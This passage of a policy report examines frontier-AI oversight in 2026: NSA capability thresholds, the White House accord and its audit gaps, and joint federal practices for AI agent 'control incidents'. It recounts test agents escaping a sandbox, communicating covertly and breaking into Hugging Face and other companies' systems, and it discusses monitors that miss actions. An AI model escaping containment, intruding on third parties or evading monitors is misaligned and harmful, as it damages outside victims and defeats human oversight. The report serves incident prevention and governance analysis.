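| Energy Department laboratories | Nuclear and radiological risks; foreign frontier AI | The department's nuclear responsibilities, AI Action Plan, work with developers | Rarely; Anthropic published a summary of the NNSA project |
| Defense Department, apart from the NSA | Possible joint tests of AI security; no confirmed general program | Presidential memorandum of June 2026 | No |

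Only the center regularly publishes results, and it had to stop for several weeks in June 2026. No agency in the table has the power to demand an unreleased model from a developer. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies but not to AI companies.

The table also shows that the center and the NSA both test hacking skills. They use different benchmarks and may get different results, so a developer could receive a mild report from one and a "covered" label from the other. By contrast, neither the order nor the memorandum gives a security agency a formal role in biological testing comparable to the NSA's role in hacking. That work appears to fall mostly to the center and whichever members of the TRAINS Taskforce choose to help.

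### Should the NSA apply its own threshold?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, no qualified outsider can tell.

This objection is a little too simple, because three departments design the benchmark together and the NSA doesn't have sole charge of it. But the order tells them to "determine the threshold" and then gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Most commentators assume this means the decision about each model. Read literally, it could mean that the director picks the threshold as well, which would strengthen the objection.

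Faults in benchmarks are common enough to make this a serious worry. GPT-5 found a few answers online during the NIST center's hacking tests, and outsiders know this because NIST checked the records and published what it found. A similar fault in the NSA's benchmark could make a model look more dangerous than it is, and the developer couldn't show this because it can't see the tasks.

The NSA also has its own interests. Defense One (2026) reported that the agency was trying more aggressively to obtain and deploy AI because models had improved. Tim Kosiba, an NSA official, told the outlet there were "a lot of conversations" with frontier developers. If the NSA wants early access to powerful models, it might be tempted to set the threshold low so that more of them qualify, though there is no public evidence that it has done so.

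The federation's main remedy is to use federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as independent assessors. These are organizations outside the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work for a federal sponsor over many years. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* describes part of their purpose as giving agencies objective technical advice. Under the federation's proposal, the Defense Department would designate suitable centers, and cleared federal officials would keep the final decision. The federation compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, under which outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies use them.

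FFRDCs are independent of AI developers because their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work, but they are less independent of the NSA. Their sponsors pay them for years at a time, and the NSA sponsors one of the four that the federation suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. A center like that might well catch a scoring error, but it would be a less convincing judge of whether its sponsor had set the threshold too low. An Energy Department laboratory might be a better choice. Most of these laboratories are also FFRDCs, but they don't answer to the Defense Department.

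The FedRAMP comparison also has a weakness. Cloud companies can read the security requirements, which draw on public NIST standards, and prepare for them. An AI developer would still face a secret test, although two groups of people would know the answers.

Defenders of the present arrangement have good reasons for keeping the benchmark secret, but these are hardly arguments against the federation's proposal. FFRDC staff with security clearances could check the benchmark without making it public. Hickok, a critic of the order, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that classification stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A secret benchmark is also harder for developers to train on, accidentally or deliberately.

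It is an even weaker argument for hiding the August framework, because a foreign hacker would learn little from rules about how long the government may keep a model or how a bank becomes a trusted partner. Hickok also notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. The NSA could report how many models it had assessed and how many it had labeled without revealing any task.

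Delay is a more serious objection. Trump rejected the first version of the order partly because he feared losing the American lead over China, and the final version cut the access period from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to 90 days, called the change a "game changer" that would let companies comply without delaying releases. Another assessor would use up some of those 30 days. The federation thinks the lost time is manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

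The August framework may already have weakened Sacks' argument. A developer can run its own final checks while the government examines an early version, but if the review can't start until a model is nearly ready to launch, more of the 30 days become delay. An outside laboratory could also provide much of what the federation wants without lengthening any review. Before a new model arrives, it could check the benchmark and the threshold by testing them on older models whose hacking skills are well known, then repeat the check once or twice a year. This wouldn't catch a mistake in the assessment of one particular model, but it should catch faults that affect every assessment.

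Some critics would move all of this work to a civilian agency. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argued that AI governance belongs in one "where it can be seen and questioned". The NIST center would be an obvious candidate, but it is small and would still need the NSA's knowledge of how real attackers work. In its present form, it could more easily provide a second opinion than take over the work.

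The federation's other proposal would give NIST a more familiar task: consulting the NSA and CISA, then publishing criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. Criteria are needed because early access is valuable and officials can currently grant it without explaining why. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party's committee early access before an election and refusing the other's. Nothing suggests this extreme case has happened. In a more ordinary case, a regional hospital group asks for access to find flaws in its own systems and gets no answer. NIST could write the criteria once, outside the 30-day review, without revealing anything about the benchmark.

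## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page promise about how the companies would control and audit their frontier models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the main author, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before a White House lunch, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support among the guests. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

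The document's title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted it on his social network as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and most people call it the accord.

### What the six companies promised

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or closely paraphrases most of the text. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

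1. "Robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned (whether they behave as their developers want), both in training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
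3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess separately whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which hears from everyone in the first three layers and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the promise about hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed over the summer that their models had reached outside systems during tests. The companies that signed the accord also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and update them as models improve. They accepted that turning the four steps into law might eventually make sense.

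Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

The accord's signatories are not the same group of companies that let the NIST center test their models. Microsoft agreed to testing in May 2026 but did not sign the accord. Meta's chief executive drafted the accord, yet in June Meta was the last major company that had not agreed to testing. Meta may prefer to choose its own auditor rather than open its models to a government one, or its lawyers may have been slow to finish the testing agreement.

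The accord includes no penalty, and nobody has the job of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he expected the companies to police each other because their businesses were at stake. Johnson described the commitments as voluntary and said they set "expectations". Earlier the same day, Trump had promised that the government wouldn't limit the development of AI.

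Breaking the promise could still get a company into legal trouble. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive their customers, and has done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. But the FTC would have to prove that the company had broken its promise, which is difficult when the promise was to have "robust" controls. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the FTC out when he listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI.

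### What could an auditor check?

The outside auditor has to determine whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends.

Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from earlier, builds a filter to block requests for help with malware. It designs the filter to catch half of them, because a stricter one would annoy ordinary programmers. An auditor sends 1,000 malicious requests, and the filter catches 520. The filter is operating as intended, so Alder passes, even though 480 requests got through. The auditor might think half is far too low, but has no minimum standard for "robust" controls to judge it against.

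The four layers closely resemble how listed American companies oversee their accounts. Managers run financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm checks again, and a committee of independent directors oversees the process. But financial auditors can judge a company's controls against an established framework, must follow detailed rules on independence (they can't own shares in a client, for example), and answer to a regulator that inspects their work. Auditors hired under the accord don't yet have such a framework, rules or regulator.

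Several of the accord's terms need a technical or legal definition before two auditors could be expected to reach the same conclusion:

| Term in the accord | What an auditor would need | Closest existing source |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust internal controls" | A minimum level of performance, and the kind of attacker the controls must withstand | NIST AI 800-1, a draft with practices but no minimum |
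| "Alignment" | A way to measure it, and a result that obliges the company to act | No agreed measure |
| Access "in unintended ways" | A record, made in advance, of which systems the model may use | Permission records for ordinary software |
| "Independent external auditor or evaluator" | Limits on other business with the company, and a right to see models and records | Independence rules for financial auditors |
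| Independent board committee | A definition that also works for private companies | Stock exchange rules for listed companies |

Because the promise calls for an "auditor or evaluator", a company can keep it with only one, though a thorough check would need both. An auditor normally examines records and procedures, and could confirm that Alder followed its testing policy without finding out that the tests were too easy. An evaluator tests the model or its safeguards. It could break through Alder's filter and still not know whether anyone at Alder reads the alerts.

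Board committees are easier to define, because stock exchanges already have rules about which directors count as independent. Those rules have limits too, since Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta and so has the final say over all its directors, including the independent ones.

The White House doesn't seem to have asked NIST or any other technical body to define these terms. Under the accord, the companies write the standards at their own meetings. NIST could supply some of the missing definitions fairly quickly, because the red-teaming advice in AI 800-1 covers most of what an auditor would need to describe how a control was tested.

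### The promises of July 2023

Joe Biden's administration had tried something similar on July 21, 2023, when it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised, among other things, to have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts, and to share information about risks. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press at the time that some commitments involved third-party oversight but didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

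Within a week of the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI acted on one of these promises by founding the Frontier Model Forum to share safety methods. They had probably planned it beforehand, so the White House may deserve only part of the credit.

Outside testing, at least by government bodies, took longer. Of the seven companies, OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements with the NIST center after 13 months, and Google and Microsoft after almost three years. The others may still have kept their word, because the 2023 text let companies choose their own experts. A company could claim to have complied whether it had paid two professors to test a model for a week or hired a large team for three months.

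The 2026 accord improves on the promises companies made in 2023 by giving the outside check a permanent place in each company and requiring a board member to hear the results. But it is weaker because it doesn't appear to make any release wait for an audit, whereas the 2023 promises included testing before release.

The accord also attracted fewer companies than the 2023 commitments. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined the 2023 commitments within two months, but no others seem to have joined the accord in its first two months. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in 2023, have still not signed the accord.

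### The Super Intelligence Force

At the September lunch, Trump talked about setting up a board of about ten people to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

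Four officials lead the Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is its chair. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, so he has experience with companies that audit and police themselves. The others are Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department; Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; and Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal government's personnel office the same year.

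The Force held its first official meeting on October 15, 2026, and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period, which ends on February 12, 2027, for working out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, and Semafor's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026) describe three pieces of work:

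- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord.
- Michael is building a system through which companies will give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.
- The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology is writing a report on AI risk. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

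The meeting didn't cover new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan. But the Force's leaders sounded much like regulators that week, telling companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility". The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

The warning has the same weakness as the accord. The leaders don't appear to have set a deadline for reporting a break-in, so a company that reports one after four days can't know whether it is late. It also isn't clear what they could do to a late company. The Force has no known power to fine anyone, but its members run or advise departments that can investigate a company or cancel its contracts, so a developer would be unwise to ignore them.

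The NIST center has no publicly announced role in the Force. None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attended the September lunch. This is surprising because he had made the center the industry's main government contact for AI testing only 16 months earlier. The center also had experience relevant to each of the three jobs, having written guidance on controls, tested models for cyber and biological risks, and, in October, published practices for handling incidents with AI agents. Its staff may be helping the Force informally, and the working group could still ask NIST for definitions before February.

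### Deadlines in December

On December 3, the Force met executives from the six companies to set deadlines under the accord, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). No company appears to have announced the start of an audit under the accord by then.

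If the companies keep to this timetable, they will choose their auditors before they have standards for the auditors to apply. This could help, because an experienced auditor might notice that a draft standard is impossible to check and get it changed. But a company can't choose an auditor for its ability to test particular controls, and the auditor will be advising on the standard while working for a client that wants to pass the audit.

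All six companies have publicly endorsed the accord, which is the lowest of the four grades of adoption. Hiring an auditor would be a step toward the highest grade, a check by an outsider, but a company doesn't reach that grade until the auditor has checked it against a standard.

### Is it better to promise first?

The accord's supporters can point to its speed. It went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week and gained a deadline for hiring auditors nine weeks later. By comparison, the NIST center's AI 800-1 is still a draft after more than two years. Chief executives can also do things that the center's staff can't, such as give a safety team a larger budget or delay a launch. And because six competitors made the same promise on the same day, each has less reason to fear that an audit will put it behind the others. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative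 Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" but argues that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The companies could move this quickly partly because they were promising things they were already doing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the signatories had already taken or promised some of the steps. Large developers will also need auditors anyway, because an Illinois law requires annual independent audits from 2028. The politicians were in a hurry too, with the midterm elections five weeks after the signing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

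Critics doubted that the promise would achieve much. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was skeptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Others told Rugaber and colleagues that the wording was too vague.

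The accord may still work even though it began with vague terms. Zuckerberg called it "a start", and six rivals were unlikely to agree on a minimum score for a malware filter in one sitting. If the January standards contain numbers and the companies publish them, the accord will have taken about four months to produce something outsiders can check, which is much faster than NIST usually works.

The companies now have less reason to be strict. They already got good publicity for signing, and every number they add to the standard gives them another way to fail it. The best evidence against this worry is that the Force set its deadlines a month after the midterms, when one might have expected the political pressure to ease.

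Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, predicts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that nobody will trust the six companies if they alone decide what safety means and who judges it. He expects the companies to focus on how far AI can develop itself, its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and whether people can control it. Security agencies would also want to know whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would want to know whether it leaks personal information.

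Nguyen expects Clayton to let the companies set up a self-regulatory organization like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Nguyen would add members from banks, health care, government laboratories and public-interest groups, who could complain publicly or to a government overseer if the companies ignored them. He suggests bringing in Sandia National Laboratories or Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute for security expertise. He also wants a forum where allies such as the UK institute can comment.

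FINRA is a helpful comparison, but it works largely because of powers the accord lacks. American law requires most stockbrokers to join, and the SEC has to approve FINRA's rules. Microsoft and Amazon could decline to sign the accord without losing any right to sell AI. A self-regulatory organization for AI could probably produce good definitions without such powers, since the six companies have plenty of expertise, but it would have trouble applying those definitions to a company that preferred to leave.

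Publishing the definitions would be a small burden on the companies and would help with the problem of trust. If Alder released its control standard in January along with its auditor's name and conclusions, a rival or a professor could point out that the filter was supposed to stop only half of malicious requests. If Alder announced only that it had hired an auditor, nobody outside the company would know to object.

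## The ten practices for incidents with AI agents

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed over the summer that their models had entered real organizations' systems during tests. On October 16, the NIST center, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such incidents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called the practices the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the environments where companies test AI models.

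### What happened over the summer

OpenAI ran its tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and the company's other systems. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first sign of trouble came in May, when agents began communicating with each other through Artifactory, a system for storing software packages. In early July, agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. They then used a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to get out of the sandbox and into Hugging Face's systems. A research model used only within OpenAI carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

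The agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve the tasks in the test, though OpenAI hadn't told them to. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies" when the tasks were hard.

According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face did not yet know that its attacker was a set of OpenAI models when it announced an unusually automated cyberattack on July 16 and reported it to local police. OpenAI disclosed its part on July 21. Its investigators also identified other outside parties whose publicly exposed passwords or keys the agents had used in the attack.

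Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases, but still judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

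Nobody knows how many such escapes there were. Johnson reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands are possible. The number depends partly on what counts as an escape, which is one reason a shared definition would help.

### From a workshop to joint guidance

On May 14, 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. The workshop grew out of the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). It covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

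Others had called for such planning earlier. The research organization RAND published a report on emergency preparedness for loss of control over AI in July 2025. IQT (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, used slides on NIST's website to warn that few organizations were ready to respond to AI failures and to promote a guidebook from 2024. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon's incident response team for cloud customers, advised organizations to decide beforehand which systems they could isolate, and to work out "the cost of doing nothing".

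The summer's events probably shaped the ten practices more than the workshop did. NIST published its report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, on November 2, more than two weeks after the practices. In its announcement, NIST still listed new resources for model developers as something to explore, although the center had just helped publish one. The content of the practices also matches the summer's events more closely. The May workshop covered AI incidents of all kinds, while the October document concentrates on training and testing, and one of its first recommendations is to stop agents from communicating outside their intended channels.

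### What counts as an incident

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident". In such an incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight.

An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an attacker hides instructions in an email and an agent follows them, the agencies don't treat that as the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply in the first few hours of an incident, when a developer may know that its agent has entered another company's network but not why.

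The word "implicit" matters for cases like Anthropic's. A developer that asks a model to hack a simulated company may never have told it to leave real companies alone, because nobody thought it could reach one, but a model that breaks into a real company has still gone beyond the intended task. The agencies also list exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as a possible control incident, so a developer can't exclude such a case by blaming its engineers.

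Besides hacking, the agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorized payments, unauthorized contact with outsiders, and misuse of physical machinery. The Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications would probably qualify. An incident can also count even if it affects no one outside the company. The definition is therefore much broader than the one in the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which concerns failures of oversight with "potentially catastrophic consequences".

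The agencies define a near-miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. By these definitions, OpenAI had at least one reportable event before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents' messages in May were arguably a near-miss, and the compromise of Artifactory in early July looks like a control incident.

In its press release, the NSA (2026) described control incidents differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switches off its monitor inside a sandbox probably counts as a control incident under the document's own definition, but a reader who saw only the press release might think it doesn't. Developers would do better to use the document's definition.

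### The ten practices

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls<br>2. Get the organization and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyze evidence<br>6. Contain and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
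| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

The agencies wrote the ten practices mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes the particular concern with unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The OpenAI case shows why, since the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have recognized the agents' activity as unsafe, according to the technical report.

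Much of the **Prepare** stage involves making decisions before anyone is under pressure. Developers should give agents only the access they need and tell them clearly what the task includes and what is off limits. They should write a policy for responding to particular scenarios, and decide which signs indicate an incident and how to score its severity. The agencies also recommend drills, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and partnerships with independent auditors and evaluators. Throughout, developers should assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in the test environment.

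**Detect.** Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. If agents take ten million actions a day and a person can review 1,000, a company would need 10,000 reviewers. With an AI monitor that flags one action in 10,000, it would need only one reviewer. That reviewer never sees what the monitor misses, though, so people also have to test the monitor and read a sample of the actions it didn't flag.

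**Respond.** Developers should have a policy for when to take a model or test offline. They also have to preserve evidence, which can conflict with the agencies' technical advice to use single-use computing infrastructure where possible. If a company deletes a temporary machine after stopping the agent, it may also delete the record of what the agent did.

**Recover.** Before agents start work again, the developer should check that its containment holds and strengthen it. The agencies want senior executives to be more involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, once staff have told them the risks. An engineer with a deadline might restart a test after fixing only the obvious flaw, but an executive who has to approve the restart is more likely to ask about others and can't later claim not to have known the risks.

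The three practices in the Report stage concern different audiences. A company whose systems an agent has entered needs technical details quickly so that it can protect itself. The government needs to know whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. The public can wait longer but needs enough detail to judge whether the developer has fixed the problem.

### An incident at Alder

Alder, the imaginary AI company, wants to know whether its next model can break into a practice network. Before the test, managers agree on a severity scale from 1 to 4, with 4 for anything that reaches another company's systems. They authorize the engineer on duty to stop a test without asking anyone. During a drill, they discover that the night engineer can't disconnect the network, so they fix that.

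At 2:10 on a Tuesday morning, a monitor flags an agent that has left the practice network. It has logged in to the servers of Birch, a small freight company, using a password it found online. The engineer confirms that Birch is a real company and stops every agent in the test at 2:25. Alder's shutdown tool saves the logs, including the agent's written reasoning, before it stops the agents.

Alder calls Birch at 3:00 and can say only which account the agent used and when, but that is enough for Birch to change the password and look for damage. If Alder waited for a full analysis, Birch would spend days with a compromised account and might call the police about an attacker Alder had already identified.

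By noon, Alder's staff have checked for instructions somebody might have planted for the agent and found none, so they record a control incident of severity 4. That afternoon Alder notifies CISA, the first government contact in its plan, and its lawyers check which state reporting deadlines apply. The Super Intelligence Force is planning a single federal channel, which would make this step simpler.

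On Thursday, engineers search older logs for similar behavior. They find that another agent entered a second company's systems three weeks earlier without setting off an alert. Alder calls that company and corrects its own report to CISA.

The following Monday, the chief executive reads a memo on how the agents got out, what the engineers have changed, how they tested the changes, and what could still go wrong. She lets the test resume, but only with an older, weaker model. Two weeks later, once both companies have secured their systems, Alder publishes an account of what happened.

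Other developers would learn much more from that account if Alder published the passage in which its agent noticed that Birch might be real and carried on than if it said only that the agent had "exceeded its intended scope". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report included essentially none of the models' own reasoning. A separate report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did quote it.

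Alder chose all of these times itself. The agencies could not penalize a competitor under the guidance for waiting until Friday to call Birch.

### What each agency added

The three agencies present themselves as joint authors and don't appear to have said who wrote which part. NIST's influence is the easiest to see, because the practices build explicitly on its Cybersecurity Framework, which organizations use to manage security risks, and on SP 800-61, its guide to incident response. Joint authorship gives the center a more prominent role than it has under Executive Order 14409.

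The NSA brings experience of how skilled attackers behave, and it reaches organizations that might ignore NIST. In its press release, the NSA recommended the practices especially to defense contractors and people who protect national security systems. It also "strongly" encouraged all organizations that use AI to adopt them, a much larger group than the developers and evaluators the agencies mainly wrote the document for. CISA's contribution is harder to identify. One guess is that it worked on the advice about notification, since it already takes reports of cyberattacks from companies.

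### How much is new?

Most of the technical advice is familiar. Nine of the ten recommendations in the first practice cite existing guidance. The exception, which is to tell agents clearly what their task is and what limits apply, still resembles the instructions that companies give human security testers. This supports the experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), who argued that companies could largely control the risks with well-established security and policy measures. Cybersecurity experts have also said that the companies' test environments lacked some of these measures over the summer.

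Some problems are new, though. Developers have to look for ways an agent could copy its own model or run it where nobody is watching. They may want to use AI systems to test their controls, but the agencies advise doing so only where an agent that goes beyond its task couldn't harm critical systems.

A bigger change is that the attack now comes from the company with the best evidence of it. In an ordinary cyberattack, the victim investigates its own systems and reports what it finds, while the attacker hides. In a control incident, the developer has the logs and may be the only one who knows that anything happened, but it also has a reputation to protect. This may be why the agencies made reporting a separate stage, while the Cybersecurity Framework treats it as part of responding and recovering.

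The recommended channel for outside reports helps only a little with this problem. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it but not that it should call OpenAI, so a hotline at OpenAI would not have helped until Hugging Face learned whom to call.

### Have developers adopted them?

Adoption of the ten practices can't yet be shown. OpenAI has changed a good deal since July, but many of the changes started before the agencies published anything. On August 19, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported stronger safeguards. A week later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report set out plans for better monitoring, tighter network controls, regular security testing and a centralized process for responding to incidents. These plans covered several of the ten practices seven weeks before the agencies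 published them, so the agencies may have learned from OpenAI rather than the other way round.

On November 2, OpenAI also announced that researchers from Cathedral, an outside firm, would help test its defenses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that in mid-November OpenAI disclosed it was monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. EconoTimes links these changes to the July incident. If they work as described, they reach the third grade of adoption, because OpenAI is doing something close to what the agencies recommend, but this doesn't show that the recommendation caused the changes.

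OpenAI has also called for binding security rules, which would go further than voluntary guidance. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published five days after the practices, urged governments to require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. This is support for binding rules in general, not a promise to follow these ten practices.

The effect of the recommendation on independent auditors will be especially hard to trace. All six companies that signed the White House accord had promised outside audits more than two weeks before the agencies recommended them. If the companies hire auditors by the end of December, the accord will be the more obvious reason. The guidance could still affect whom they hire. Critics have complained that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead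 of established security firms. A developer could reasonably want both, since the small organizations know more about how models behave and security firms know more about investigating break-ins.

It would be better evidence if a developer started to report "control incidents" and "near-misses" in the agencies' sense, or published a severity scale and a rule about who can restart a test. These practices are specific enough that a company would be unlikely to arrive at all of them by chance.

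### Fast guidance without penalties

The agencies published the practices 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure. A regulation would probably have taken much longer. Speed was valuable because companies were still running the same kinds of tests, and a good recommendation in October could prevent an incident within weeks. The agencies labeled the document version 1.0 and expect new technical solutions to change the details.

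There was also a good case for not fixing thresholds yet. An obvious threshold would have been to count only incidents that reach another organization's systems. Under that rule, no one would have had to record that OpenAI's agents exchanged messages in May or compromised Artifactory in July, though these were the warnings that mattered. The agencies' broader definition covers both events.

The drawback is that developers decide for themselves what is "significant". The agencies ask each organization to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Suppose Alder records 40 control incidents in a year and a competitor records two. Alder may have worse controls, better monitors, or a broader definition, and outsiders can't tell which. Alder therefore looks reckless even if it recorded more incidents only because it was more thorough.

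Aviation has partly solved this problem. American pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally won't penalize those who report within ten days. Avoiding a penalty gives pilots a reason to report. The ten practices carry no penalties to waive, so they can't give developers a similar incentive.

Two days before the agencies published their guidance, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A mandate would be premature for much of the technical advice, because the agencies expect it to change. If Congress wrote detailed rules about sandboxes, they could be out of date within a year.

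The duty to warn victims is different because a law could impose it without first settling how to score severity or how to build a sandbox. Alder would only have to know that its agent had been in someone else's systems. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is a little harsh, since the agencies do recommend coordinating with affected parties and giving outsiders a way to report incidents, but a recommendation to Alder doesn't give Birch a right to be warned.

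## The UK institute's work on best practice

Four days before the American agencies published their ten practices, the UK institute announced that it wanted to work out best practice with the companies that build frontier models. It can't give these companies orders, and nearly all are headquartered abroad. Several had nevertheless given it early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their safeguards after its tests.

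### How the institute started

Britain tried to influence developers before it had an institute. In autumn 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Large developers now commonly publish such policies as frontier frameworks. Anthropic had already published one that September, so the government was partly spreading an existing practice, but the summit gave other companies a deadline.

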